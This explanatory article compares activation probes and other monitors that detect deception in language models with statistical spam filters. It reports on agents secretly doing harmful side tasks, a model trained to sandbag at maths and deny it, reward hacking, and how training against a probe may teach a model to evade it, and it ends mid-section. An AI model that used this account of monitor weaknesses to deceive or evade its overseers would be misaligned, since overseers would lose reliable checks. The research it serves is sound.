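# What Happens to Detectors of a Model's Internal States When Models Are Trained Against Them

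## Spam filters, probes and what makes a detector a target

Detectors of a model's internal states are small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes while processing text to estimate whether, say, the model is lying or a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers call the numbers activations and the classifier a probe. A probe is one kind of monitor, which is any system that watches a model and flags bad behaviour, whether it reads activations, the model's written reasoning or its finished outputs. Google DeepMind already runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes are appealing partly because the model has already computed its activations, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

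Developers use most probes only to monitor models. They could also use a probe's score in training, lowering the model's reward whenever the probe fires, in the hope of getting a more honest model. The same training might instead produce a model that lies in ways the probe misses. The experimental record on this is short, but spam filters are statistical classifiers too, and senders have been rewriting their messages to get past them for more than two decades. The arithmetic is nearly the same for both, but easier to follow for spam filters, whose inputs are words.

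### How a spam filter reaches a verdict

A statistical spam filter starts from two sets of mail, one spam and one legitimate, and counts how often each word occurs in each. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter built from about 4,000 messages of each kind. The filter used the counts to estimate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. A message containing "sex" had a 0.97 chance of being spam on that evidence alone, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 chance. "Shortest", which occurred mostly in legitimate mail, got 0.047.

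The filter then has to combine the words, and Bayes' rule gives the recipe. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. The odds that a message is spam are

P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = [P(message | spam) / P(message | legitimate)] × [P(spam) / P(legitimate)]

Nobody can estimate P(message | spam) directly, since almost every message is new. The naive Bayes method gets round this by assuming that, within each pile, words occur independently of one another. The probability of a message is then the product of the probabilities of its words. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

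log odds of spam = Σ xᵢ · [log P(wordᵢ | spam) − log P(wordᵢ | legitimate)] + log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)]

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs. The bracket after it is the word's log-likelihood ratio: positive for words commoner in spam, negative for words commoner in legitimate mail. The last term carries the overall share of spam in the mail stream. (*Pretzel* (2016), a paper on filtering encrypted e-mail, works through the same derivation line by line.)

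Two of Graham's words have spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, which correspond to log odds of about 3.5 and 4.6. These add up to 8.1, which converts back to 99.97%, the figure Graham gives for a message with both words and no other evidence. Adding "shortest", which is evidence against spam at about −3.0, lowers the total to 5.1, or 99.4%.

The independence assumption is false, since words like "special" and "offers" tend to appear together, and the resulting probabilities are too extreme. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues did not trust the numbers as probabilities, but they kept the method because it sorted mail well. By 2006, it was very popular in both commercial and open-source filters, according to *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* by Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras.

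Graham's filter marked a message as spam if its estimated probability of being spam was above 0.9, while Sahami and colleagues used a threshold of 0.999. The choice of threshold reflects a judgment about how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through. In *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, a threshold of 0.999 means that blocking one legitimate message is considered as bad as letting 999 spam messages through.

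### The same sum, on activations

At each layer, and for each word or word fragment (token) of the text, a language model produces a vector h, typically with thousands of entries. A linear probe gives every entry a weight, multiplies, adds up the results and adds a constant b. Set beside the filter, it looks like this:

spam filter: score = w · x + b, where x holds the word counts

linear probe: score = w · h + b, where h holds the activations

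In both cases, a score above the threshold raises a flag. The textbook section *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* defines a linear classifier as one that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and includes naive Bayes as an example. The university notes *Linear Separators* give each word's weight as its log-likelihood ratio, as in the sum above.

To train a probe, researchers run texts labelled honest or deceptive, or harmless or harmful, through the model and record the activations. An optimizer then adjusts w and b so that deceptive or harmful texts score high and the others score low. Kramár and colleagues minimize cross-entropy, a loss that grows steeply as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero. A text has many tokens, so the probe must also combine information across them. The simplest method is to average the score over all tokens. Other designs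 take the maximum or learn which tokens to weight most. Some recent probes are small nonlinear neural networks, but they also compare a single score with a threshold.

Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately from word counts, whereas an optimizer fits all of a probe's weights together. The more important difference is in the inputs. A spammer can directly add or delete the words that a filter takes as input, but a probe's inputs are activations, which change only when the text or the model's own weights change.

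In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used spam to test how few positive examples a probe can learn from, because real cases of a misbehaving model may be rare. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, using the Enron-Spam e-mails that Metsis and colleagues had published for testing naive Bayes. With only one to ten spam e-mails to train on, the best probes did better when they also had 1,750 legitimate e-mails than when they had equally few of each.

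### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a probe scores nine replies and flags those above a threshold of 5. The four deceptive replies score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five honest ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The probe flags three of the four deceptive replies, so its true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases caught, is 75%. It also flags one of the five honest replies, so its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good cases wrongly flagged, is 20%.

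The AUC ignores the threshold and looks only at ranking. It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random good one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs in the example, and in 17 of them the deceptive reply scores higher, which gives an AUC of 0.85. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being TPR plotted against FPR as the threshold moves. Many papers write AUROC for the same quantity.)

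If every score then fell by 5, perhaps because the model had changed a little since someone fitted the probe, the ranking would stay the same and the AUC would still be 0.85. But no reply would clear the threshold, so the TPR would be zero. A researcher who reported only AUC would see no change, even though the operator's alarm would never go off. Moving the threshold would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the failure.

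The two measures can also give different results without any shift. If every lie scores above 98 of every 100 honest texts and below the other two, the AUC is a high 0.98. But a threshold that allows only one false alarm per 100 honest texts would catch no lies.

Operators want thresholds that strict because bad cases are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, an FPR of 1% produces 999 false alarms, against at most 100 genuine ones. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a detector that never fires would be right 99.9% of the time. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) also calls accuracy misleading for e-mail filtering, where losing a legitimate message is usually far worse than letting a spam into the inbox. Using words alone, the 1998 filter by Sahami and colleagues had a TPR of 94.3% and an FPR of 6.6%. With hand-picked phrases and facts such as the sender's type of domain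 added, the figures were 98.3% and zero, though the whole collection held only 211 legitimate messages.

### How accurate probes are when nothing works against them

The best probes now perform about as well as monitors that need much more compute. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a statement the model believes to be false, and trained several kinds of probe on them. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a harmful side task alongside their ordinary work. The strongest probes reached AUCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena test suite and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976.

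The gap is much wider at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. However, the team set each threshold using the test data, which isn't possible for a deployed monitor, and they name false positives as a likely obstacle to real use.

Some of their tests cannot be passed by reading the text alone. In one, two models both deny having a particular hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only one is telling the truth. A probe on the activations told the two apart with an AUC of 0.995. It did much worse on a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it (0.63), and the researchers suspect that this model did not really believe it had the goal it was denying.

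Other results from 2026 are worse, especially at strict thresholds. A linear probe for falsified claims in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, had an AUC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a 2% FPR and only 18.9% at 1%, much as in the imaginary case of the 98 honest texts. The five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on deception of a kind outside their training data, and caught 2 to 8% of cases at a 1% FPR.

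A change of setting can break a probe even when no adversary is involved. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts, it missed 13.69% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. When they placed such requests in very long prompts full of program code, which nobody had tuned against the probe, it missed 99.13%. The few suspicious tokens had little effect on an average taken over hundreds of thousands of innocent ones. A probe that takes the highest average over any short stretch of text missed only 3.03%.

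Ordinary training can do similar damage. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute compared models that were merely instructed to lie with models fine-tuned to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest cases correctly passed, for which 0.5 is chance. One probe, a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fell from 0.85 on the instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. Its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. So the scores still held a fair amount of information about lying, but the threshold, which the team had set so that 1% of ordinary answers would trip it, was in the wrong place to use it. (Thresholds had caused trouble for this design before. Its inventors reported a TPR of at least 96% at a 1% FPR, and after correcting an error in the calibration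 code Cooney and colleagues got 73.2%.)

The training of those models did not use any detector's scores. The team also fitted every probe afresh to each model, so the drop cannot come from using probes fitted to an earlier model. Part of the drop may reflect the kind of lie, because the Goldowsky-Dill probe also did badly when models were only instructed to keep the gender secret. Another probe, which reads the activations after the question "did you lie?", did well on the instructed models but lost accuracy on the trained ones, which points to fine-tuning as a cause. When an experiment trains a model against a probe, a fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of evasion by itself, and the experimenters need a comparison model that had the same training without the probe.

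### Training, reward and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A reward function scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses with above-average reward more likely. Over many rounds, the average reward rises. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses. The algorithm doesn't take into account how a response earned its reward. If the reward has a flaw, such as a coding test that passes when the program merely prints the expected answer, training will strengthen responses that exploit it, which is called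 reward hacking.

Developers commonly restrain this process with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They keep a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before the training began, and charge the policy for departing from it:

adjusted reward = reward − β · log [P(response | policy) / P(response | reference)]

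Suppose the policy gives a certain response with probability 20%, and the reference model gives it with probability 2%. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 from its reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase its reward.

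Hollinsworth and colleagues used such a penalty to build one of their test models, which secretly steers business customers toward a fictional cloud provider. The penalty kept the model's behaviour with non-paying users close to the original. It is calculated only from the probabilities of responses, so it does not directly penalise changes to the activations, which a probe uses as input.

A developer can use a probe's score in training by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. The score then becomes an optimization target, meaning a measure that someone benefits from changing or that a training process pushes up or down.

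### Goodhart's law and who reacts to a detector

The general warning about such measures is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A linear detector's weights record which features went along with spam, or with lying, in the labelled examples. Removing the lie will usually lower the score, but so can other changes to those features. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly or how far a measure decays, and it doesn't rule out that the easiest way to lower the score is to behave better. How much it matters for a detector therefore depends on who is reacting to the detector and what they can change.

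Sometimes the people or models producing the text take no account of the detector, and its mistakes come from limited training data or changes in the world. Spam filters would make some of these mistakes even if spammers ignored them. Fawcett describes how "nigeria" and "assistance" became signs of spam only when a particular bank-transfer fraud became common. The probe accuracies above were also measured under these conditions.

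Spammers are outsiders who can change only the text of their messages to get past a filter. Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that this left them only two ways past a Bayesian filter, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. A user who disguises a harmful request to a chatbot can also change only the text, so the chatbot's weights stay the same. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories, the probe they had selected for further work missed 42% of them, compared with about 9% of the plain versions. The defender can collect the disguised requests, label them and refit the probe.

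Once the probe's score is used in training, each update changes the weights that turn text into activations, so the same sentence may produce different activations afterwards. A spammer can't change how a filter processes text by editing an e-mail. The training algorithm also gets far more feedback than a spammer, because it receives a score for every response it samples, while a spammer may never learn which messages a filter stopped. But the developer controls the training setup, including the size of the penalty, the value of β, when to refit the probe, and whether to keep another detector out of training as a check. The developer also wants the model to stop the behavior that the probe detects, whereas a spam filter can't make spammers stop sending spam.

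## How spammers and filters adapted to each other

When an e-mail provider deploys a spam filter, spammers find out which of their messages still arrive and rewrite the others. The filter then misses more spam until the provider collects some of the new messages and retrains it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, calls this a reactive arms race because each side adapts only to what the other has already done. Fawcett pointed out that studying spam as a fixed collection of texts misses this process. Spammers want filters to be unable to tell their mail from legitimate mail, and they respond whenever filters improve, so the spam a filter faces keeps drifting away from its training examples.

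### From keyword rules to distorted spellings

The first filters were lists of hand-written rules. In an example from American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?*, a rule might delete any message with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line, but the user would have to write another to catch "Cheap softwares!!" Early spam was still easy to catch this way because it was predictable. Fawcett recalls subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and messages addressed to "Undisclosed_recipients". When filters also began to search the body of a message for words like "viagra", senders wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put HTML comments, which mail programs don't display, between the letters.

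Statistical filters spared people the work of writing rules, and at first they rarely needed retraining. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes how Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then didn't update it for many months. Words like "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. As more providers installed filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add, and Microsoft had to retrain more often and on more mail. By 2007 it was asking more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day to label a message, and it could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour.

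Before a bulk mailing, spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent test messages to them until they understood how to beat the filter. Some kept watching the accounts during the mailing so that they could change the message if it stopped arriving. Microsoft deployed some techniques that had worked well on a broad range of old mail, and found that spammers had adapted within a week.

Distorted spellings work against a statistical filter because each weight belongs to one exact string of characters. A filter that wasn't trained on "v1agra" has no weight for it, and the large positive weight of "viagra" isn't added to the sum. The advantage doesn't last, since legitimate senders never write "v1agra". Once the provider has retrained the filter on a few such messages, the distorted word is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one was. Fawcett notes that some filters also strip out stray punctuation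 and bogus HTML before processing the words, and count their presence as further evidence. Distorted text is also harder for people to read and makes spam look less trustworthy, according to a presentation published by Virus Bulletin (2006).

Spammers targeting Hotmail dropped a trick that was easy to detect and made more use of one that could be harder to detect. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with their HTML character codes, which is easy to detect because legitimate mail rarely encodes a plain "e". Spammers stopped shortly after Microsoft and others began detecting it, and by 2004 the share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word, and some are hard to detect.

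In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported a similar turnover in 28 million spams that the security company Sophos collected between July 2003 and April 2004. HTML comments became rarer. The Hotmail category may have grown despite this because it also included other tags. Senders still favoured white text on a white background, which hid innocent words from the reader. About 80% of the spam contained some trick, but the share with none was growing. Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised that the tricks made their messages easier to spot.

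Changing the spelling still works against newer kinds of filter, at least in the laboratory. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes DeepWordBug, a program that makes small changes to the characters of a text. These changes cut the accuracy of a deep-learning classifier on the Enron spam collection from 99% to 40%.

### Outweighing the evidence with innocent words

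A sender can also keep the words that suggest spam and add others that lower the message's spam score. Suppose an advertisement contains two words that are each 20 times more likely to occur in spam than in legitimate mail, and that the two kinds of mail are equally common, so the last term of the naive Bayes sum is zero. Each word adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the log odds, for a total of about 6.0. The odds of spam are 20 × 20 = 400 to 1, a probability of 99.75%.

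The spammer now adds words that are half as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail. Each adds log ½, or about −0.69, to the total. Eight of them lower the total to 0.4, so the filter still rates the message as more likely spam than not. A ninth lowers it to −0.2, which is below a threshold of even odds, even though the message still contains both of the original words and the whole advertisement.

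Spammers can get a message through with fewer innocent words if the filter is more cautious about blocking legitimate mail. Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and adding six innocent words brings the message below it.

The example also shows why the trick stops working with repeated use. If the spammer reuses the same nine words in enough messages, they become as common in spam as in legitimate mail. After retraining, each word contributes log 1, which is zero, and the total returns to 6.0. If the words become more common in spam than in legitimate mail, they raise the score.

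Words with negative weights are hard for a spammer to find, and random words from a dictionary mostly fail. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviews the published tests, including one of his own in which only 0.04% of short spams with random words added got through. He then sent one user 10,000 spams with random words, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam through, though the method would have failed if remote images had been blocked.

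Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tried to get spam past filters by adding common English words, with mixed results. They made 1,000 versions of one short spam for each number of added words. With 50 words added, the open-source filter SpamBayes labelled 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and was unsure about the rest. With 100 words, it passed 943 as legitimate. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version. According to Graham-Cumming, critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily.

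### How many words it takes

The most careful measurements come from Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They built two linear filters from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used logistic regression, in which an optimizer fits all the weights together, as in training a linear probe. They set both thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though some of the messages counted as false positives were spam that users had mislabelled. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to beat, as the example with Graham's threshold would suggest.

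Lowd and Meek measured an attack by taking the blocked spam with the median score and calculating how many added words would lower that score to the filter's threshold. The same words would also get every lower-scoring blocked spam past the filter, which is half of all blocked spam. They therefore calculated the well-known result that half of blocked spam gets through from the average weights of the words, without counting delivered messages.

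Random dictionary words made spam look slightly more like spam to the filters, probably because so many spammers had already used them. Words that were frequent in news reports, Usenet posts or general English helped, but the sender would have needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were frequent in such texts but rare in a public archive of spam worked much better. With the right collection of texts, fewer than 150 were enough against either filter, and the sender never had to contact the filter.

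Sending test messages reduced the number further. The sender starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message just over the threshold. The sender then adds dictionary words to that message, one at a time, and keeps each word that gets it through. A longer version of the procedure also identifies which of these words have the largest weights.

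| How the sender picks the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 (no test messages) | 149 (no test messages) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

The logistic regression filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. But it gave a few words very large negative weights, and a sender who could find those words needed to add only nine to get spam past it. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against a sender who gets feedback from it.

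The size of the target determines whether it's worth sending tens of thousands of test messages. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million messages past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Graham had argued in 2002 that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job, which spammers can't guess. The Hotmail experiment doesn't test this, since all users shared the same filters.

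Lowd and Meek then tested whether retraining could restore the filters. They first added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100 words. The amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked fell by 63% with the quickly found words and by 87% with the best words. For logistic regression, it fell by more than 99% in both cases. They then retrained the filters with examples of the altered spam and tested them on other spam with words from the same list. Both filters then blocked within about 1.5% of the amount they had blocked before the attack. Lowd and Meek did not simulate a spammer searching for new words after the retraining, and could only hope that providers would retrain faster than spammers could search.

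Retraining on such messages can also make a filter flag more legitimate mail, because it comes to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam. In tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, which Graham-Cumming reviews, common English words in the training spam reduced precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, from 84% to 67% in one case and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming also tried exploiting retraining in a different way. He took a filter that trained itself on every message and flooded it with spams containing a single nonsense word, to dilute the probabilities of all the real spam words. This got 101 spams delivered, but took 341,700 extra messages.

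### Image spam

Spammers who distort or add words still leave text for the filter to analyze. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting the whole advertisement into a picture. The text around the picture could be random and harmless, which left the filter no incriminating words to count. Retraining on such messages changes the weights the filter gives to words, but the words no longer carry the advertisement, so providers had to make their filters measure something else.

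Spammers and filter makers then adapted to each other several times in a few years. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman recount that spammers first kept the pictures on websites and put only a link in the message. Many providers blocked linked images, so spammers embedded the pictures in the e-mail. Millions of messages initially carried the same picture, so filter makers matched new images against known ones. Spammers then randomized each copy, and some cut the picture into pieces that fitted together only when the mail program displayed them.

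Filter makers also tried software that reads text in images. Goodman and colleagues considered it too slow for mail servers and probably not accurate enough against an opponent. Spammers added visual noise to defeat it, which made the pictures look much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Researchers then trained classifiers on low-level visual features of the images. Image spam peaked in 2006 and 2007, then declined. In *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), a Microsoft spam analyst called image spam the first major campaign they had seen that was good at evading filters, and wrote that most filters had since adapted.

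### Which tricks died out

These episodes are the ones people remembered, and they may not be typical. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb studied hundreds of tricks at once. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with a large set of hand-written tests, each for one feature of how spammers build their messages. They ran 495 of these tests on an archive averaging about 39,000 spams per month and measured the share of each month's spam that triggered each test.

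They sorted the curves into three groups. For 236 tests (48%), the share fell to zero or nearly zero, which they called extinction. For 64 tests (13%), the share held up through the end of the period even though a filter could detect the trick, which they called co-existence. The other 195 curves (39%) fluctuated too much to fit either pattern or mixed the two.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spams from a personal mail server and a group of South African schools. They classed 51% of the tests as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as complex. Their extinction figure is not quite comparable with Pu and Webb's, though the two are close. Pu and Webb never published their rule for sorting the curves, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counted tests as extinct if they had been consistently absent. Some of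 their "extinct" tricks may therefore never have been common. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, in which many of the tests were different.

A trick can disappear for reasons unrelated to filters, so Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues included filters in their analysis in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spams from 1998 to 2010. For each release, they counted how many of its new rules the average spam triggered in each year. The count fell after every release except the 2009 one, which had only just come out. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

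Calais Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers noticed each release and dropped the tricks it detected. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear even if no spammer reacted to the rules. Developers write rules from spam they have already seen, so the rules would fit that spam best and fit later spam less well as its content changed for other reasons.

The histories of individual tricks are more informative. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam before the 2002 release to 1% after it. An invalid form of the message ID that Microsoft Outlook generates fell from 23% to 1% after the 2003 release. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began detecting them in 2003, and became less common only after 2008. HTML tricks began to decline at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb had attributed this decline to filters, and Calais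 Guerra and colleagues agree, because SpamAssassin introduced rules against the tricks in 2004. Those rules came too late to have started the decline, although other companies' filters may have.

Many spammers hardly adapted at all. Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which filter releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the archive, was spam that even old releases usually caught, perhaps because it named products like Viagra without disguise. Such messages still made up about a fifth of the spam at the end of the study, and some of their senders may have been using outdated mailing software. Spammers differ in skill and don't all respond to a filter at the same time.

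### Telling adaptation from a change of topic

Fawcett treats changes in what spammers are selling as a separate kind of drift. In April 2003, for example, a large number of spam messages advertised packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". These messages soon tapered off, and most of the words peculiar to them stopped being useful for prediction. The bank-transfer fraud that had made "nigeria" a sign of spam declined after police arrested the people behind it, and filters contributed little to that decline.

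Fawcett looked for such bursts by comparing each word's frequency in every week of 2002 with its weekly average for the year. A word counted as bursting if it appeared more than four times in the week and a chi-squared test put the chance of such a departure below 1%. Words connected with the fraud burst together in the spring, and "christmas" did so at the end of the year. The test shows when the vocabulary changed but not why, since a distorted spelling adopted to beat a filter would also produce a burst.

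The amount of spam varies as well. Fawcett combined one archive of spam with his own saved mail and estimated that spam made up between about 67% and 99% of a user's weekly mail during 2002. Over that range, the last term in the naive Bayes sum moves from 0.7 to 4.6, even if no spammer alters a message. That change is as large as the effect of five or six of the innocent words in the example above.

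A filter's accuracy can fall even if no one has adapted to it, just as a probe can lose accuracy on a fine-tuned model that hasn't learned to evade it. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft separated the possible causes by recording, for each message in two sets of Hotmail spam collected about a year apart, both the product it advertised and the tricks it used to get past filters. According to notes on his talk from Apache (2004), the foundation that hosts SpamAssassin, ads for products like Viagra grew from 17% to 34% of spam, while graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. The average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73. One trick, adding links to respectable websites, was absent in 2003 and appeared in 10% of spam in 2004. Changes in demand could explain the shift from pornography to pills, but pill sellers have no obvious reason to link to respectable websites except to get past filters.

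Pu and Webb's method also removes part of the influence of topics, since many SpamAssassin tests check for oddities in how a message is built and would respond in the same way to spam for mortgages or medicines. But some tests do depend on the topic. Judging by its name, one of the tests that Calais Guerra and colleagues list as co-existing seems to check for drug names, and its share may have risen from 1% to 8% simply because more people were advertising drugs.

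Comparing different tricks over the same period gives even better evidence. At Hotmail, the easily detected trick vanished while one that was harder to detect doubled, and a change in what spammers were selling wouldn't explain why the two went in opposite directions. Lowd and Meek's experiment rules out that explanation most clearly, because they added words to the same messages that the filters had been blocking. The topic stayed the same, so only the added words could have made the filters less accurate. But the experiment can't show how often real spammers did this.

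Estimates of how fast spam changes also differ. In a 2004 study that Calais Guerra and colleagues describe, Terry Sullivan reduced the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 spams to two combined measures. One stayed constant over time and accounted for 70% of the variation between messages, while the other changed and accounted for 16%. He concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. But when they ran old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Spammers were clearly reacting to filters, but the researchers couldn't tell whether spam was getting harder to detect or spammers were just rotating from one trick to another.

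## The mathematics of an adversary who answers the classifier

A simple model of spammers' costs and gains predicts that they will rotate among tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tre
ats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a mail provider. Each tries to maximize its own payoff, and its best move depends on what the other has done.

### The sender's best change and the provider's reply

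The sender starts with a message x that the filter blocks. Each possible change, such as adding a word, costs the sender something and lowers the log odds of spam by some amount. The sender looks for the cheapest set of changes that is large enough:

minimize the total cost of the changes, subject to: total fall in log odds ≥ score of x − threshold

The sender then makes these changes only if

total cost < value of a delivered message − value of a blocked one

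A spammer won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Finding the set of edits that gets it past the classifier while changing it least is a version of the knapsack problem, which can take very long to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the solution as closely as they like by rounding the log odds.

The provider's payoffs determine the threshold. Writing U for the provider's payoff from each outcome, the filter should block a message if

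P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) > [U(deliver legitimate) − U(block legitimate)] / [U(block spam) − U(deliver spam)]

In one setting that Dalvi and colleagues tested, the filter earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for missing a spam message and loses 10 for blocking a legitimate one. It should then block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1.

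A provider who expects the sender to make changes has to revise only one quantity, the probability that a spam looks like a given message x′:

new P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the sender would send as x′

The provider can calculate this before seeing any altered spam, but only by knowing the sender's costs.

### One round in numbers

Suppose a filter checks only for the words "offer" and "meeting". "Offer" occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, while "meeting" occurs in 10% of spam and 40% of legitimate mail. Within each kind of mail, the words occur independently. For 1,000 messages of each kind, the numbers are:

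| Words in the message | Legitimate | Spam at first | Odds of spam | Spam after the change | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "offer" only | 60 | 720 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| "offer" and "meeting" | 40 | 80 | 2 | 800 | 20 |
| "meeting" only | 360 | 20 | 0.06 | 20 | 0.06 |
| neither | 540 | 180 | 0.33 | 180 | 0.33 |

At first, the only messages above the threshold of 5.5 are those with "offer" alone. The filter blocks 720 spam messages and 60 legitimate ones, which earns the provider 720 − 280 + 940 − 600 = 780 points.

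The sender can add words but not remove them. It scores 20 points more for a delivered spam than for a blocked one and loses 3 points for adding "meeting" to a message, so it adds the word to all 720 blocked messages. They all get through, and the provider's total falls to −660. If the sender had lost 25 points for adding the word, it would have left the messages unchanged.

The provider now recalculates. With the 720 altered messages added to the 80 that already had both words, 800 spams contain both, so the filter starts blocking messages with both words and stops blocking those with "offer" alone. It catches all 800 spams and blocks only 40 legitimate messages, for a total of 1,160, more than before the attack. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments. Because the sender rarely sent spam unaltered, the filter could let through legitimate messages that resembled unaltered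 spam.

The sender's best reply is to stop adding "meeting". The 720 original messages get through again, the provider's total falls to −280, and the next refit brings back the first filter. If all four stages of this cycle last equally long, the provider averages 250 points. Blocking every message that contains "offer" would earn 500 points at every stage. This filter catches 800 spam messages whatever the sender adds, but it also blocks 100 legitimate ones.

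Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on real mail, including 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the sender could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, but a filter adjusted for the expected additions missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Against a sender who replaced words with synonyms, the same kind of adjustment reduced missed spams from 408 to 164.

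They also repeated the word-adding game for many rounds. The provider's payoff kept alternating between two values. Innocent words that the sender added in one round became signs of spam, so the sender dropped them, and they then looked innocent again.

The filter recovered under conditions that favoured the provider. The provider knew the sender's exact costs, and the sender prepared for an ordinary naive Bayes filter, not suspecting that the provider had anticipated the changes.

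### A sender who can only send test messages

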